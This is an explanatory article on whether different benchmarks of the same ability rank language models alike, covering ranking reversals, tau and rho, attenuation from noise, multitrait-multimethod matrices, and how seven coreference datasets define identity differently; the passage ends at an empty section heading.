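# Do benchmarks of the same ability rank language models the same way? Convergent validity and ranking reversals in NLP evaluation

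## Benchmarks, rankings and what it means for a ranking to reverse

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer programs to handle human language, a benchmark is a standard test. Researchers run many language models on the same test, score the answers and rank the models from best to worst. They usually conclude that the top model is better at a general ability, such as reasoning, reading or working out what a pronoun refers to, and not just at answering these particular questions. But most of these abilities have several benchmarks, and the rankings do not always agree. One model may score higher than another on one reading test and lower on the next. Psychologists, who had the same problem with personality tests, use the term convergent validity for the degree to which different measurements of the same thing agree.

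### What goes into a benchmark

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark as a task format, a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, and a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's answers into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as its worked example, a well-known mathematics benchmark of grade-school word problems with short answers. A model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the key, so a lucky guess earns full credit while a sound solution with a slip in the last line earns none. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) also counts the public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores, as a component of a benchmark.

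The habit of trusting the ranking more than the score comes largely from image recognition. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models kept roughly the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The essay expresses less confidence in rankings of language models, because evaluators rarely know what text a model was trained on, and a weaker model can rank higher if that text happened to prepare it for the test.

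### The ability and the way of measuring it

Reasoning ability can't be observed directly. In measurement theory, such a thing is a construct, and the concrete way of measuring it is an operationalization. For a benchmark, the operationalization includes the data, the rules for marking correct answers, the task format and the scoring.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. The simplest way to measure it is to look up the person's income. A retired doctor with a paid-off house and a small pension would then score low, because income, even when recorded accurately, leaves out most of what "status" means. Income itself can also be measured wrongly. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period, so £1,000 paid on March 30 and another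 £1,000 on April 29 could look like a monthly income of £2,000. Better dates would fix that error, but income would still be a poor measure of the doctor's status.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the gap between score and ability with the formula M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the added assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. If the test questions are independent of the models, drawn independently from one source and numerous enough, the scores support a claim about how the models would do on more questions from that source. The claim that one model reasons better than another needs further assumptions, such as that grade-school word problems are a fair stand-in for reasoning.

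Subramonian and colleagues distinguish disagreements over what a task is from disagreements over how a benchmark measures it. They surveyed 46 NLP practitioners about eight tasks, and no task received the top rating from every respondent for having a clear and consistent definition. Coreference resolution was among the higher-rated tasks, which is a little surprising given how differently its datasets define it.

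### Coreference and the F1 score

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the PreCo dataset: "When holes in the ground form, trees fall into them and die". Here a program should link "them" to the holes.

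Each such expression is a mention. Annotators, the people who mark the correct answers, decide which mentions belong together, and the program makes its own predictions. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a benchmark counts links between pairs of mentions. (Real coreference metrics are more elaborate.) Write TP, for "true positives", for the number of predicted links that the annotators also marked. Then

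- precision = TP / predicted, the share of the program's links that are right;
- recall = TP / annotated, the share of the right links that the program finds.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Putting the fractions in and cancelling leaves

F1 = 2TP / (predicted + annotated).

F1 is the number of correct predictions divided by the average of the number of links the program predicted and the number the annotators marked. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) sets out this interpretation formally.

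Suppose the annotators marked 100 links. Program A predicts 120 links and gets 80 right, so its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 160/220, or 73%. Program B predicts only 60 and gets 54 right, so its precision is 90%, its recall 54% and its F1 108/160, or 67.5%. Program A therefore has the higher F1. The denominator of F1 includes the number of annotated links, so a program's score depends partly on how many links the annotators chose to mark.

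### Counting reversals

A ranking reversal occurs when model A scores above model B on one benchmark and below it on another. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) call this a "pairwise inversion" in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. Each reversal involves a pair of models, so a summary of how well two whole rankings agree can start by counting the reversed pairs.

Here are invented scores for five models on three benchmarks, with ranks in parentheses.

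| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 (1) | 71 (2) | 64 (3) |
| B | 84 (2) | 73 (1) | 69 (1) |
| C | 79 (3) | 66 (3) | 67 (2) |
| D | 70 (4) | 52 (5) | 55 (4) |
| E | 63 (5) | 55 (4) | 48 (5) |

Five models make ten pairs. Between X and Y, eight pairs keep their order and two (A with B, and D with E) reverse. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and is about 0 for unrelated rankings. Between X and Z, two pairs (A with B, and A with C) reverse, so tau is again 0.6.

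Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For X and Y the squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For X and Z, A drops two places, which brings the sum to 6 and rho to 0.7. Rho falls further when one model moves a long way, while tau treats every reversed pair alike. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a rho of 0.8 in one study does not indicate better agreement than a tau of 0.6 in another.

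Tau has the advantage that it converts straight back into pairs. If no models tie and a share q of pairs is reversed, then tau = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, which gives

q = (1 − tau) / 2.

A tau of 0.8 therefore means that 10% of pairs are reversed, a tau of 0.52 means 24%, and a tau of 0.22 means 39%. Shuffling the models at random would reverse half the pairs on average, so 39% is much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

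The percentage of pairs ordered correctly can also be converted to tau. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict what happens when someone changes a company, compares its own ranking with one based on real changes. Its ranking placed the better forecaster higher in 89% of model pairs, equivalent to a tau of about 0.78. The ranking from LMArena, a popular leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers, did so in 60% of the 55 pairs it could order, equivalent to a tau of only 0.2.

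Tau gives the pair at the top no more weight than the pair at the bottom, although someone choosing a single model cares mostly about the top. In the table, that person would pick A based on X and B based on Y or Z. Tau also depends on which models are compared. Adding some very weak models to a list of strong ones creates many pairs that any sensible test would order correctly, so tau rises even though the rankings of the strong models, which people are choosing between, haven't changed.

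### Lower scores, same order

All five models in the table score lower on Y than on X, but that drop is separate from the two reversals. If every model had lost exactly 15 points, tau would be 1.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports tests of existing image models on a new set of pictures. Accuracy on the new pictures was roughly 1.62 times the old accuracy minus 65.5 points, so a model at 95% would land near 88%, and one at 90% near 80%. Models that fit this line exactly all lose points, but they stay in the same order because the line slopes upwards. Models that sit off the line can change places. Adding the Cutout training technique to one network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old test and about 1.5 on the new one, enough to pass a close rival.

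Changing only the wording of questions has produced a similar pattern in language models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five paraphrases of nearly every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 did worse with the new wording. Yet tau between the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5% of pairs of models switched order. The models ranged from near-random guessing to an average score of 87%, and such a wide range makes a high tau easier to get.

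Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, explain that contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, changes a ranking only when some models have memorised more of the test than others. If every model has memorised about the same share, all scores rise together. Across 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When Xiao and Cheng added a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, it fell 17 places on the paraphrases, which shows that the method could detect a real problem.

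A ranking can therefore stay stable even when the scores change. But these experiments made only small changes to the test, using new pictures for the same ten classes or new wording for the same questions. Two separately built benchmarks for one ability may differ in data, marking rules, format and scoring at the same time. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes the expectation that they will still rank the same models highly as "implicit but often untested".

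### Noise, a different construct, or a flaw

Noise alone may cause a ranking to reverse between two benchmarks of the same ability. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gap between two such models has a standard error of about 1.8 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to miss the same questions. A one-point lead could therefore easily vanish on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that varying the prompts also moved some of the 15 models it tested by up to ten places on one metric. Scores in the middle of the table were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model several ranks, though the strong and weak groups stayed apart. Checking for noise is not hard, but it is uncommon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles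 presenting benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Another possibility is that the benchmarks share a name but measure different constructs. The PreCo passage about the holes mentions trees in two consecutive sentences, and PreCo's annotators linked the two mentions. Porada and colleagues found that a leading model trained on OntoNotes, another coreference dataset, did not link them. OntoNotes mostly does not treat two general nouns like these as coreferent, so the model's output would be correct under OntoNotes's rules even though PreCo counts it as an error. A lower score for that reason is poor evidence that the model is worse at coreference.

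Two benchmarks may also disagree because one of them has a flaw. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Two pairs of tasks that looked alike ranked the models very differently, with taus of 0.29 and 0.24, meaning that roughly 36% and 38% of model pairs were reversed. They traced most of the disagreement to differences in whether the scoring gave partial credit and how it handled alternative names for the same answer. They also found that one benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so the software cut it off before it had answered. Fixing this and leaving room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.

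Tau is the same whichever of these causes is responsible for a reversal, but each calls for a different response. Adding test questions will settle a reversal caused by noise, but not one caused by annotators defining "coreference" differently. If a benchmark is flawed, it needs to be repaired, and its old ranking can then be ignored. If the benchmarks measure different constructs, both rankings may be correct, each for the construct it measures.

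The line between a flaw and a different construct is not always clear. Berriche and colleagues accept that there are defensible alternatives to partial credit, and someone who gives marks for a near miss arguably wants to measure a slightly different ability from someone who gives none. Porada and colleagues found the same problem with compound modifiers (words placed before a noun, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities"). PreCo's annotators can mark any such word as a mention, while OntoNotes allows only some proper nouns. Such a rule could be a practical instruction to keep annotators consistent or part of what the dataset's creators mean by coreference, and it is often unclear from the documentation which it is.

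## What convergent validity requires of a comparison between benchmarks

Two reading benchmarks may rank models in the same order because both measure reading, or because both are multiple-choice tests and some models handle that format better than others. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out a way to tell which explanation is right. They treated every test as a combination of a trait, their word for a construct, and a method. A questionnaire about honesty partly measures honesty and partly measures how far people like to describe themselves in flattering terms. Because that tendency affects answers to both, scores on two questionnaires can agree more closely than the trait alone would make them, which is called a method effect.

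Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods as similar as possible, and validity is the agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Paraphrasing a benchmark's questions, as Lunardi and colleagues did, is therefore much closer to a check of reliability. The high taus they found suggest that rewording changes the rankings little, but they don't show whether a multiple-choice exam and a set of essay questions would rank the same models alike.

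### A small multitrait-multimethod matrix

A single correlation between two tests can't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to correlate every pair of the resulting tests in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is one with invented Pearson correlations for 40 models on four benchmarks. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, here each benchmark's correlation with a repeat of itself.

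| | Reading, multiple choice | Maths, multiple choice | Reading, free response | Maths, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Reading, free response | 0.62 | 0.41 | (0.80) | |
| Maths, free response | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.58 | (0.85) |

The evidence for convergent validity is the correlation between benchmarks that test the same ability in different formats, which is 0.62 for reading and 0.66 for maths. Campbell and Fiske required such correlations to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. They also required them to exceed the correlations between benchmarks that share neither ability nor format, which here are 0.41 and 0.38. They wrote that published tests frequently failed this second requirement, though it may seem too obvious to state.

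A harder requirement is that benchmarks of the same ability correlate more strongly than benchmarks of different abilities in the same format. The two multiple-choice benchmarks fail this test because they correlate at 0.70, above both same-ability correlations (0.62 and 0.66). A model's score on multiple-choice reading therefore predicts its multiple-choice maths score better than its free-response reading score. The two free-response benchmarks pass, with a correlation of 0.58. Pairs that share neither ability nor format correlate at about 0.4, so sharing the multiple-choice format seems to add about 0.3 and sharing the free-response format nearly 0.2. Campbell and Fiske also required that the abilities relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three abilities.

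Real data often look worse than the invented table. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, so children who rated a classmate as courteous evidently tended to rate the same classmate as honest too. But peer ratings and association scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

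The comparison with other abilities tests discriminant validity. Without it, the correlation of 0.62 between the two reading benchmarks is poor evidence for a distinct reading ability, because strong language models tend to do well at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites two earlier analyses that averaged the correlations between all pairs of benchmarks in a collection, whatever their subject. The average was 0.56 in one, with 29 models, and 0.73 in the other, with 591, so the correlation between the reading benchmarks falls between the two averages. Kearns makes the same point about mathematics. If scores on two maths benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with scores on a history quiz, they may reflect only a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

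Psychologists have rejected tests for correlating too highly with tests of other abilities. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the same kind of task from a test of mental alertness. The results gave little sign of a separate social intelligence. Passing such a comparison never settles what a test measures, since a reading benchmark that differs from the available maths benchmarks might still measure something else, such as general knowledge.

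NLP benchmarks rarely offer the variety of methods that a multitrait-multimethod matrix needs. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmark articles they reviewed scored at least some answers by exact matching, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Two benchmarks that share questions will agree partly for that reason, whatever the questions measure.

Campbell and Fiske compared their correlations by eye. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the logic of the matrix but criticise its lack of significance tests. They also criticise its use of raw correlations, which mix real differences between tests with measurement error. They instead use several indicators for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations with the error removed, and test each comparison for significance.

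### How noise lowers a correlation

For two benchmarks, the effect of measurement error is simple enough to work out by hand. Write each model's score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average the model would get over endless repeats of the same kind of test. (A true score in this sense can still be a score for the wrong ability.) Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the models' true scores. If the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they widen the spread of each set of scores without changing the covariance between them. Dividing the same covariance by larger spreads gives a smaller correlation:

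observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Measurement error lowers the observed correlation between two benchmarks, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.56, or about 0.67. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would be observed as about 0.75.

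The formula can also be used to correct an observed correlation for noise. In the invented matrix, dividing the 0.62 correlation between the reading benchmarks by √(0.90 × 0.80) gives 0.73. The same correction raises the 0.70 between the two multiple-choice benchmarks to 0.79. Noise therefore doesn't explain why the multiple-choice benchmarks correlate more strongly than the reading benchmarks do.

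One way to estimate a benchmark's reliability is to split its questions at random into two halves and calculate the correlation, r, between models' scores on them. Because the full benchmark is twice as long as each half, its scores are less noisy, and the usual estimate of its reliability is 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.67 between halves gives a reliability of 0.80.

Reliability depends on how widely the models' true scores vary, as well as on the questions. With 1,000 questions and a score of about 80%, the standard error of 1.3 points gives a variance of 1.6. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25), the reliability is 25/26.6, or 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the reliability is 1/2.6, or 0.38. Two benchmarks of this length could then measure exactly the same ability and still correlate at only about 0.38.

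The attenuation formula doesn't carry over directly to Kendall's tau. It is derived from variances and covariances, while tau counts only which model of each pair is ahead, so the effect of noise on tau depends on how many models have similar scores. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the exact conversion is tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r). A true r of 0.9 then corresponds to a tau of 0.71, and the observed r of 0.67 to a tau of 0.47, so noise reduces r by a quarter and tau by about a third. Leaderboard scores may be far from normal, so simulating the noise is safer.

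Comparing scores on two halves of a benchmark's questions shows only the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness. The jump makes either score hard to believe, and a check within a single year could easily miss the problem. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka report in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that minor changes in how evaluators implement a benchmark can alter the ranking of language models. Two halves of a benchmark run with the same code would share the effects of that implementation, so they would still agree with each other.

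### The choice of models and of a reference benchmark

Developers often justify a new benchmark by showing that its results correlate with those of an established one. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls this benchmark agreement testing. It uses published results for dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 models to examine how much the measured agreement depends on choices that developers tend to make arbitrarily.

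The comparison has to use the same models on both benchmarks, with ranks recomputed within that shared group. Ranking third out of 100 on one leaderboard and seventh out of 20 on another doesn't show whether the two benchmarks agree. Perlitz and colleagues set a minimum of five shared models, which is low because a single reversed pair among five models lowers tau by 0.2. When they drew small groups of models at random, the standard deviation of tau across draws approached 0.25. For LMArena and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included.

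They also compared random groups of models with groups of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in third to seventh place. Benchmarks agreed less on neighbours than on random groups of the same size, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. They remark that the top three models almost never come out in the same order on different benchmarks. This is roughly what the attenuation formula predicts, because neighbours differ little in ability while the noise stays the same. So disagreement about the top three is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure different abilities. Strong agreement on closely ranked models is more informative, since both benchmarks must be fairly reliable to produce it.

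A narrow range can also affect one ability more than another, which Campbell and Fiske considered a more serious hazard than a narrow range on everything. If all the models score close to full marks on reading but are still spread out on maths, every correlation involving reading will fall. Reading may then look badly measured when the low correlations are due to the choice of models.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of reference benchmark. Across 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with LMArena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. AlpacaEval therefore ordered 9% of model pairs differently from LMArena, and more than 21% differently from MT-Bench. Yet LMArena and MT-Bench had a tau of 0.87 with each other, and many people would accept either as a reference. A developer validating the same new benchmark would report high or mediocre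 agreement depending on which of the two they picked.

The gap is even wider for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a tau of 0.81 with MMLU and 0.36 with LMArena. But MMLU is one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so part of the 0.81 comes from comparing MMLU with itself.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several suitable benchmarks into one reference, using at least ten models drawn at random from the whole range, and reporting agreement separately for broad and narrow groups of models. Together with their advice on thresholds, these steps cut the standard deviation of the agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. An average of six multiple-choice exams is a steadier reference than one exam, but a new multiple-choice exam will still agree with it partly because they share a format. Someone choosing between the best two models also still needs the results for narrow groups.

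Perlitz and colleagues' advice on thresholds is more debatable. Researchers often call agreement "high" when a correlation exceeds a fixed value such as 0.8, and some have used the same value for different coefficients. In Perlitz and colleagues' pairs of benchmarks, Pearson's r was roughly 0.86 × tau + 0.21, so an r of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of only about 0.69. They instead propose accepting a new benchmark if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This threshold adjusts for the models and the coefficient, but if the existing benchmarks agree poorly with the reference, a poor new one will pass too.

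### Testing whether a reversal is more than noise

Suppose model A beats model B on benchmark X and loses to it on benchmark Y. A paired bootstrap shows whether sampling error could account for the switch. For benchmark X:

1. Record whether each model answered each question correctly.
2. Draw a new list of questions of the same length at random, allowing repeats, and use the same list for both models.
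3. Subtract B's score on that list from A's.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The same calculation gives a range for benchmark Y. There is good evidence of a reversal if the range for X is entirely above zero and the range for Y is entirely below it.

Testing both models on the same questions matters because questions that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference between their scores. Say A scores 84% and B scores 82% on 1,000 questions. If A alone is right on 50 questions and B alone on 30, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead is about 0.3 to 3.7 points. If A alone is right on 160 and B alone on 140, it is about −1.4 to 5.4 points. The total scores are the same in both cases, so a leaderboard that publishes only totals doesn't give enough information to run this test.

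A clear lead for model A on benchmark X and a small, uncertain lead for model B on benchmark Y are commonly mistaken for a reversal, but the models may be tied on Y. The data might still show that A's advantage is larger on X than on Y, which can be tested by bootstrapping the difference between A's margins over B on the two benchmarks. That would be a finding about the benchmarks, but a weaker one than a change in which model is better.

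Resampling should draw whole documents when several questions share a passage or many coreference links come from one text. Errors within a document tend to be correlated, so treating them as independent makes the resulting interval too narrow. For each resample, F1 should be calculated from the total numbers of correct, predicted and annotated links, because averaging the F1 scores of single documents would give a different measure.

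Searching many pairs of models for reversals requires a stricter test. If model A truly leads model B on benchmark X and the two are truly tied on benchmark Y, chance will produce an apparent reversal about 2.5% of the time. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so searching all of them could turn up quite a few false reversals.

The bootstrap over questions also treats each model's answers as fixed. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found that repeated runs often vary more than would be expected from simple statistics of right and wrong answers, especially for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). For such tests, it is better to run each model several times and resample both the runs and the tasks.

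### When invalid benchmarks agree

Even when scores are reliable and two benchmarks agree well above chance, their agreement is only as informative as the benchmark used for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach define convergent validity as correlation with measurements whose validity researchers have already established. They illustrate the risk of relying on unvalidated measurements with COMPAS, software that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other software that relies on arrests. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a "false sense of security", because both programs have the same fault.

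Two reading benchmarks in different formats could also agree closely while measuring hardly any reading, if a model can answer their questions from general knowledge without reading the passage. Comparing them with a general-knowledge benchmark could expose the problem, but only if someone thinks to include one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the matrix to 56 benchmarks, notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been shown to have construct validity, so developers usually have to compare a new benchmark with others that may be invalid too.

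Jacobs and Wallach want a new measurement to differ slightly from an old one, with reasons for the differences. They point out that a new measurement that matches the old one exactly is probably unnecessary, while one that differs a lot invites suspicion. A new reading benchmark would meet this standard if it ranked most models as the old one does but moved down those that had learned to exploit a flaw in the old questions.

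### Contested and composite abilities

Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because the correlation alone can't show why two measures of a trait don't converge. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing.

Campbell and Fiske argued that with only one method nobody can tell the trait from the method, so they asked for some convergence between different methods and accepted that it would be incomplete. They disagreed with a more radical view, close to one the physicist Percy Bridgman held in the 1920s, that different ways of measuring always define different concepts. On that view, each benchmark would have its own ability and no two could contradict each other. Campbell and Fiske's position seems right for benchmarks too, because people who cite a reading score nearly always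 mean to say something about reading beyond that test.

A fair comparison therefore needs a shared definition of the ability, which many abilities lack. In a survey by Subramonian and colleagues, practitioners rated how clearly the field defines a task on a scale of 1 to 6. Ratings ranged from 2 to 6 for both sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The sample was small and mostly academic, but the papers that introduce benchmarks show similar differences. XSum, a summarisation benchmark, was introduced as a test of whether models could produce new wording and handle various subject areas. CNN/Daily Mail, another summarisation benchmark, was introduced as a test of knowledge from outside the text. A model could be better at one and worse at the other even if neither benchmark is flawed.

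Subramonian and colleagues found that tasks with clearer definitions tended to have better-regarded benchmarks, but clarity was only weakly linked to how well the metrics were regarded. Practitioners thought machine translation was fairly well defined but its metrics were poor. If two translation benchmarks disagree, it is probably better to examine the scoring before the meaning of "translation".

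An ability can also be a composite of parts that need not vary together. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, is the sum of 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A test of breathing alone and a test of muscle tone alone might rank two babies in opposite order, and both could be accurate, because a baby can breathe well and have poor muscle tone. "Reasoning" may be a similar composite. If one benchmark tests arithmetic and another tests planning, a low correlation between them could mean that these are separate skills, and their average would depend on how much weight each is given.

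Researchers can easily excuse any disagreement between benchmarks after the fact by saying that the ability has several parts. This explanation is more convincing if the benchmarks' developers named the parts beforehand, and if benchmarks of the same part agree better than benchmarks of different parts. The second condition applies the multitrait-multimethod comparison to parts of one ability instead of to separate abilities.

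Many benchmark papers give too little information to assess convergent validity. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the 445 articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. The reviewers classed 61.2% of the target abilities as composites. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities, so most offered no evidence of convergence. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who independently read the same 46 articles showed only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

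Even coreference resolution, which the surveyed practitioners rated among the clearer tasks, depends on identity, a concept Subramonian and colleagues consider contested.

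## Seven coreference datasets that annotate different things

Which coreference model scores highest can depend on how a dataset defines identity. Porada and colleagues trained one coreference program separately on three datasets and tested the three resulting models on seven. They reported total scores and also scores for each kind of mention (disaggregated evaluation). On one test set, the ranking for nouns such as "bicycles" or "a farm" was the exact reverse of the ranking for all mentions. Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), reports the same experiments and suggests an explanation for one of the odder results.

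### Who annotated what

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Words | Test documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversation, web pages, the Bible | Experts | 1,632,000 | 348 |
| PreCo | English exams for Chinese school students | Trained university students | 12,493,000 | 500 |
| Phrase Detectives | Wikipedia, fiction, technical text | Players of an online game; experts for the test set | 1,321,000 | 45 |
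| OntoGUM | Many genres, from academic papers to vlogs | Linguistics students, then automatic conversion | 204,000 | 24 |
| LitBank | English-language fiction, 1719–1922 | Experts | 211,000 | 10 |
| ARRAU | News and spoken conversation | Experts | 348,000 | 75 |
| MMC | Scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* | Crowdworkers; specialists for the test set | 324,000 | 133 |

*Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (Yu, Paun and colleagues, 2022) describes the Phrase Detectives game, in which at least eight players judge each mention and at least four check each proposed interpretation. Players had finished only 72% of the documents, so Yu and colleagues used a coreference model to fill the gaps in the rest. Experts annotated the test documents, following a fuller set of rules than the players had. Similarly, for MMC, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2022), in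 *Multilingual Coreference Resolution in Multiparty Dialogue*, had one crowdworker annotate each training scene but two specialists annotate each test scene. So even when a model is trained and tested on the same dataset, the test annotations can be of a different kind from the training annotations.

### Six differences in the rules

Porada and colleagues compared the annotation rules of OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives, the three datasets they used for training. The table shows whether annotators may mark the two expressions in each example as coreferent under each dataset's rules. Most of the examples come from the *PreCo* paper (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2018).

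| Kind of mention | Example | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic nouns | "Parents" are busy; "parents" should get involved | No, except in headlines | Yes | Yes |
| Verb phrases | Sales "grew"; "the growth" is exciting | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Appositives | "John", "a linguist I know" | Separate relation | Yes | Separate relation |
| Copular predicates | "John" is "a good teacher" | No | Yes | Separate relation |
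| Nested mentions | "he himself", with "himself" inside it | Only the longer one, if both have the same head word | Yes | In some cases |
| Compound modifiers | "Wheat" is important; "wheat" fields are everywhere | Only some proper nouns | Yes | No explicit limit |

A generic noun refers to a kind of thing and not to a particular one, like "trees" in the PreCo passage about holes. OntoNotes's annotators may still link "parents" to a later "they". An appositive is a phrase placed next to another to describe the same thing, and a copular predicate follows a linking verb such as "be". Phrase Detectives records both, but as something other than coreference. (Porada and colleagues say at one point that copular predicates count as coreference there, but their own table of rules and Yu and colleagues' comparison both say otherwise.)

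The other datasets mix these rules. Zheng and colleagues started from the OntoNotes rules but simplified them in much the same way as PreCo. ARRAU's annotators may link generic nouns to each other. In *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*, Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019) kept OntoNotes's rule on generic nouns for LitBank, but they marked only people, organisations, vehicles and three kinds of place, which excludes objects such as a ring, even if it matters to a novel's plot.

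Porada and colleagues class the first four differences in the table as differences in the definition of coreference and the last two as differences in the annotation rules, but the two categories overlap. If appositives count as coreference, annotators have to mark shorter phrases inside a longer one, so the definition partly settles the rule on nesting. Chen and colleagues changed several OntoNotes rules for PreCo to make the definition more consistent and easier for annotators to understand, so a practical concern also changed the definition. PreCo's full guidelines aren't public, so outsiders have to infer its definition from the paper and the data.

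Some rules are plainly practical. When OntoNotes annotators link a verb phrase to a later noun, they mark only the main verb as the mention, even if the noun refers to the whole phrase. The disagreement over copular predicates is conceptual. Bamman and colleagues argue that in "John is a doctor", "a doctor" describes John but doesn't refer to him. They point to examples from novels such as "She was not to be described as a tall girl", where linking "she" to "a tall girl" would be absurd. PreCo's rule is simpler to apply, but a dataset annotated with it arguably measures a different construct.

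A narrower definition can also make annotators more consistent. LitBank's annotators agreed with each other at 95.5 out of 100 on MUC, a standard coreference score, compared with 83.0 for OntoNotes and 77.5 for PreCo. Bamman and colleagues suspect that the limited categories and the use of only three well-trained annotators both helped. LitBank's annotations may therefore be more reliable partly because they cover less of what people usually mean by coreference.

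### B-cubed and the CoNLL score

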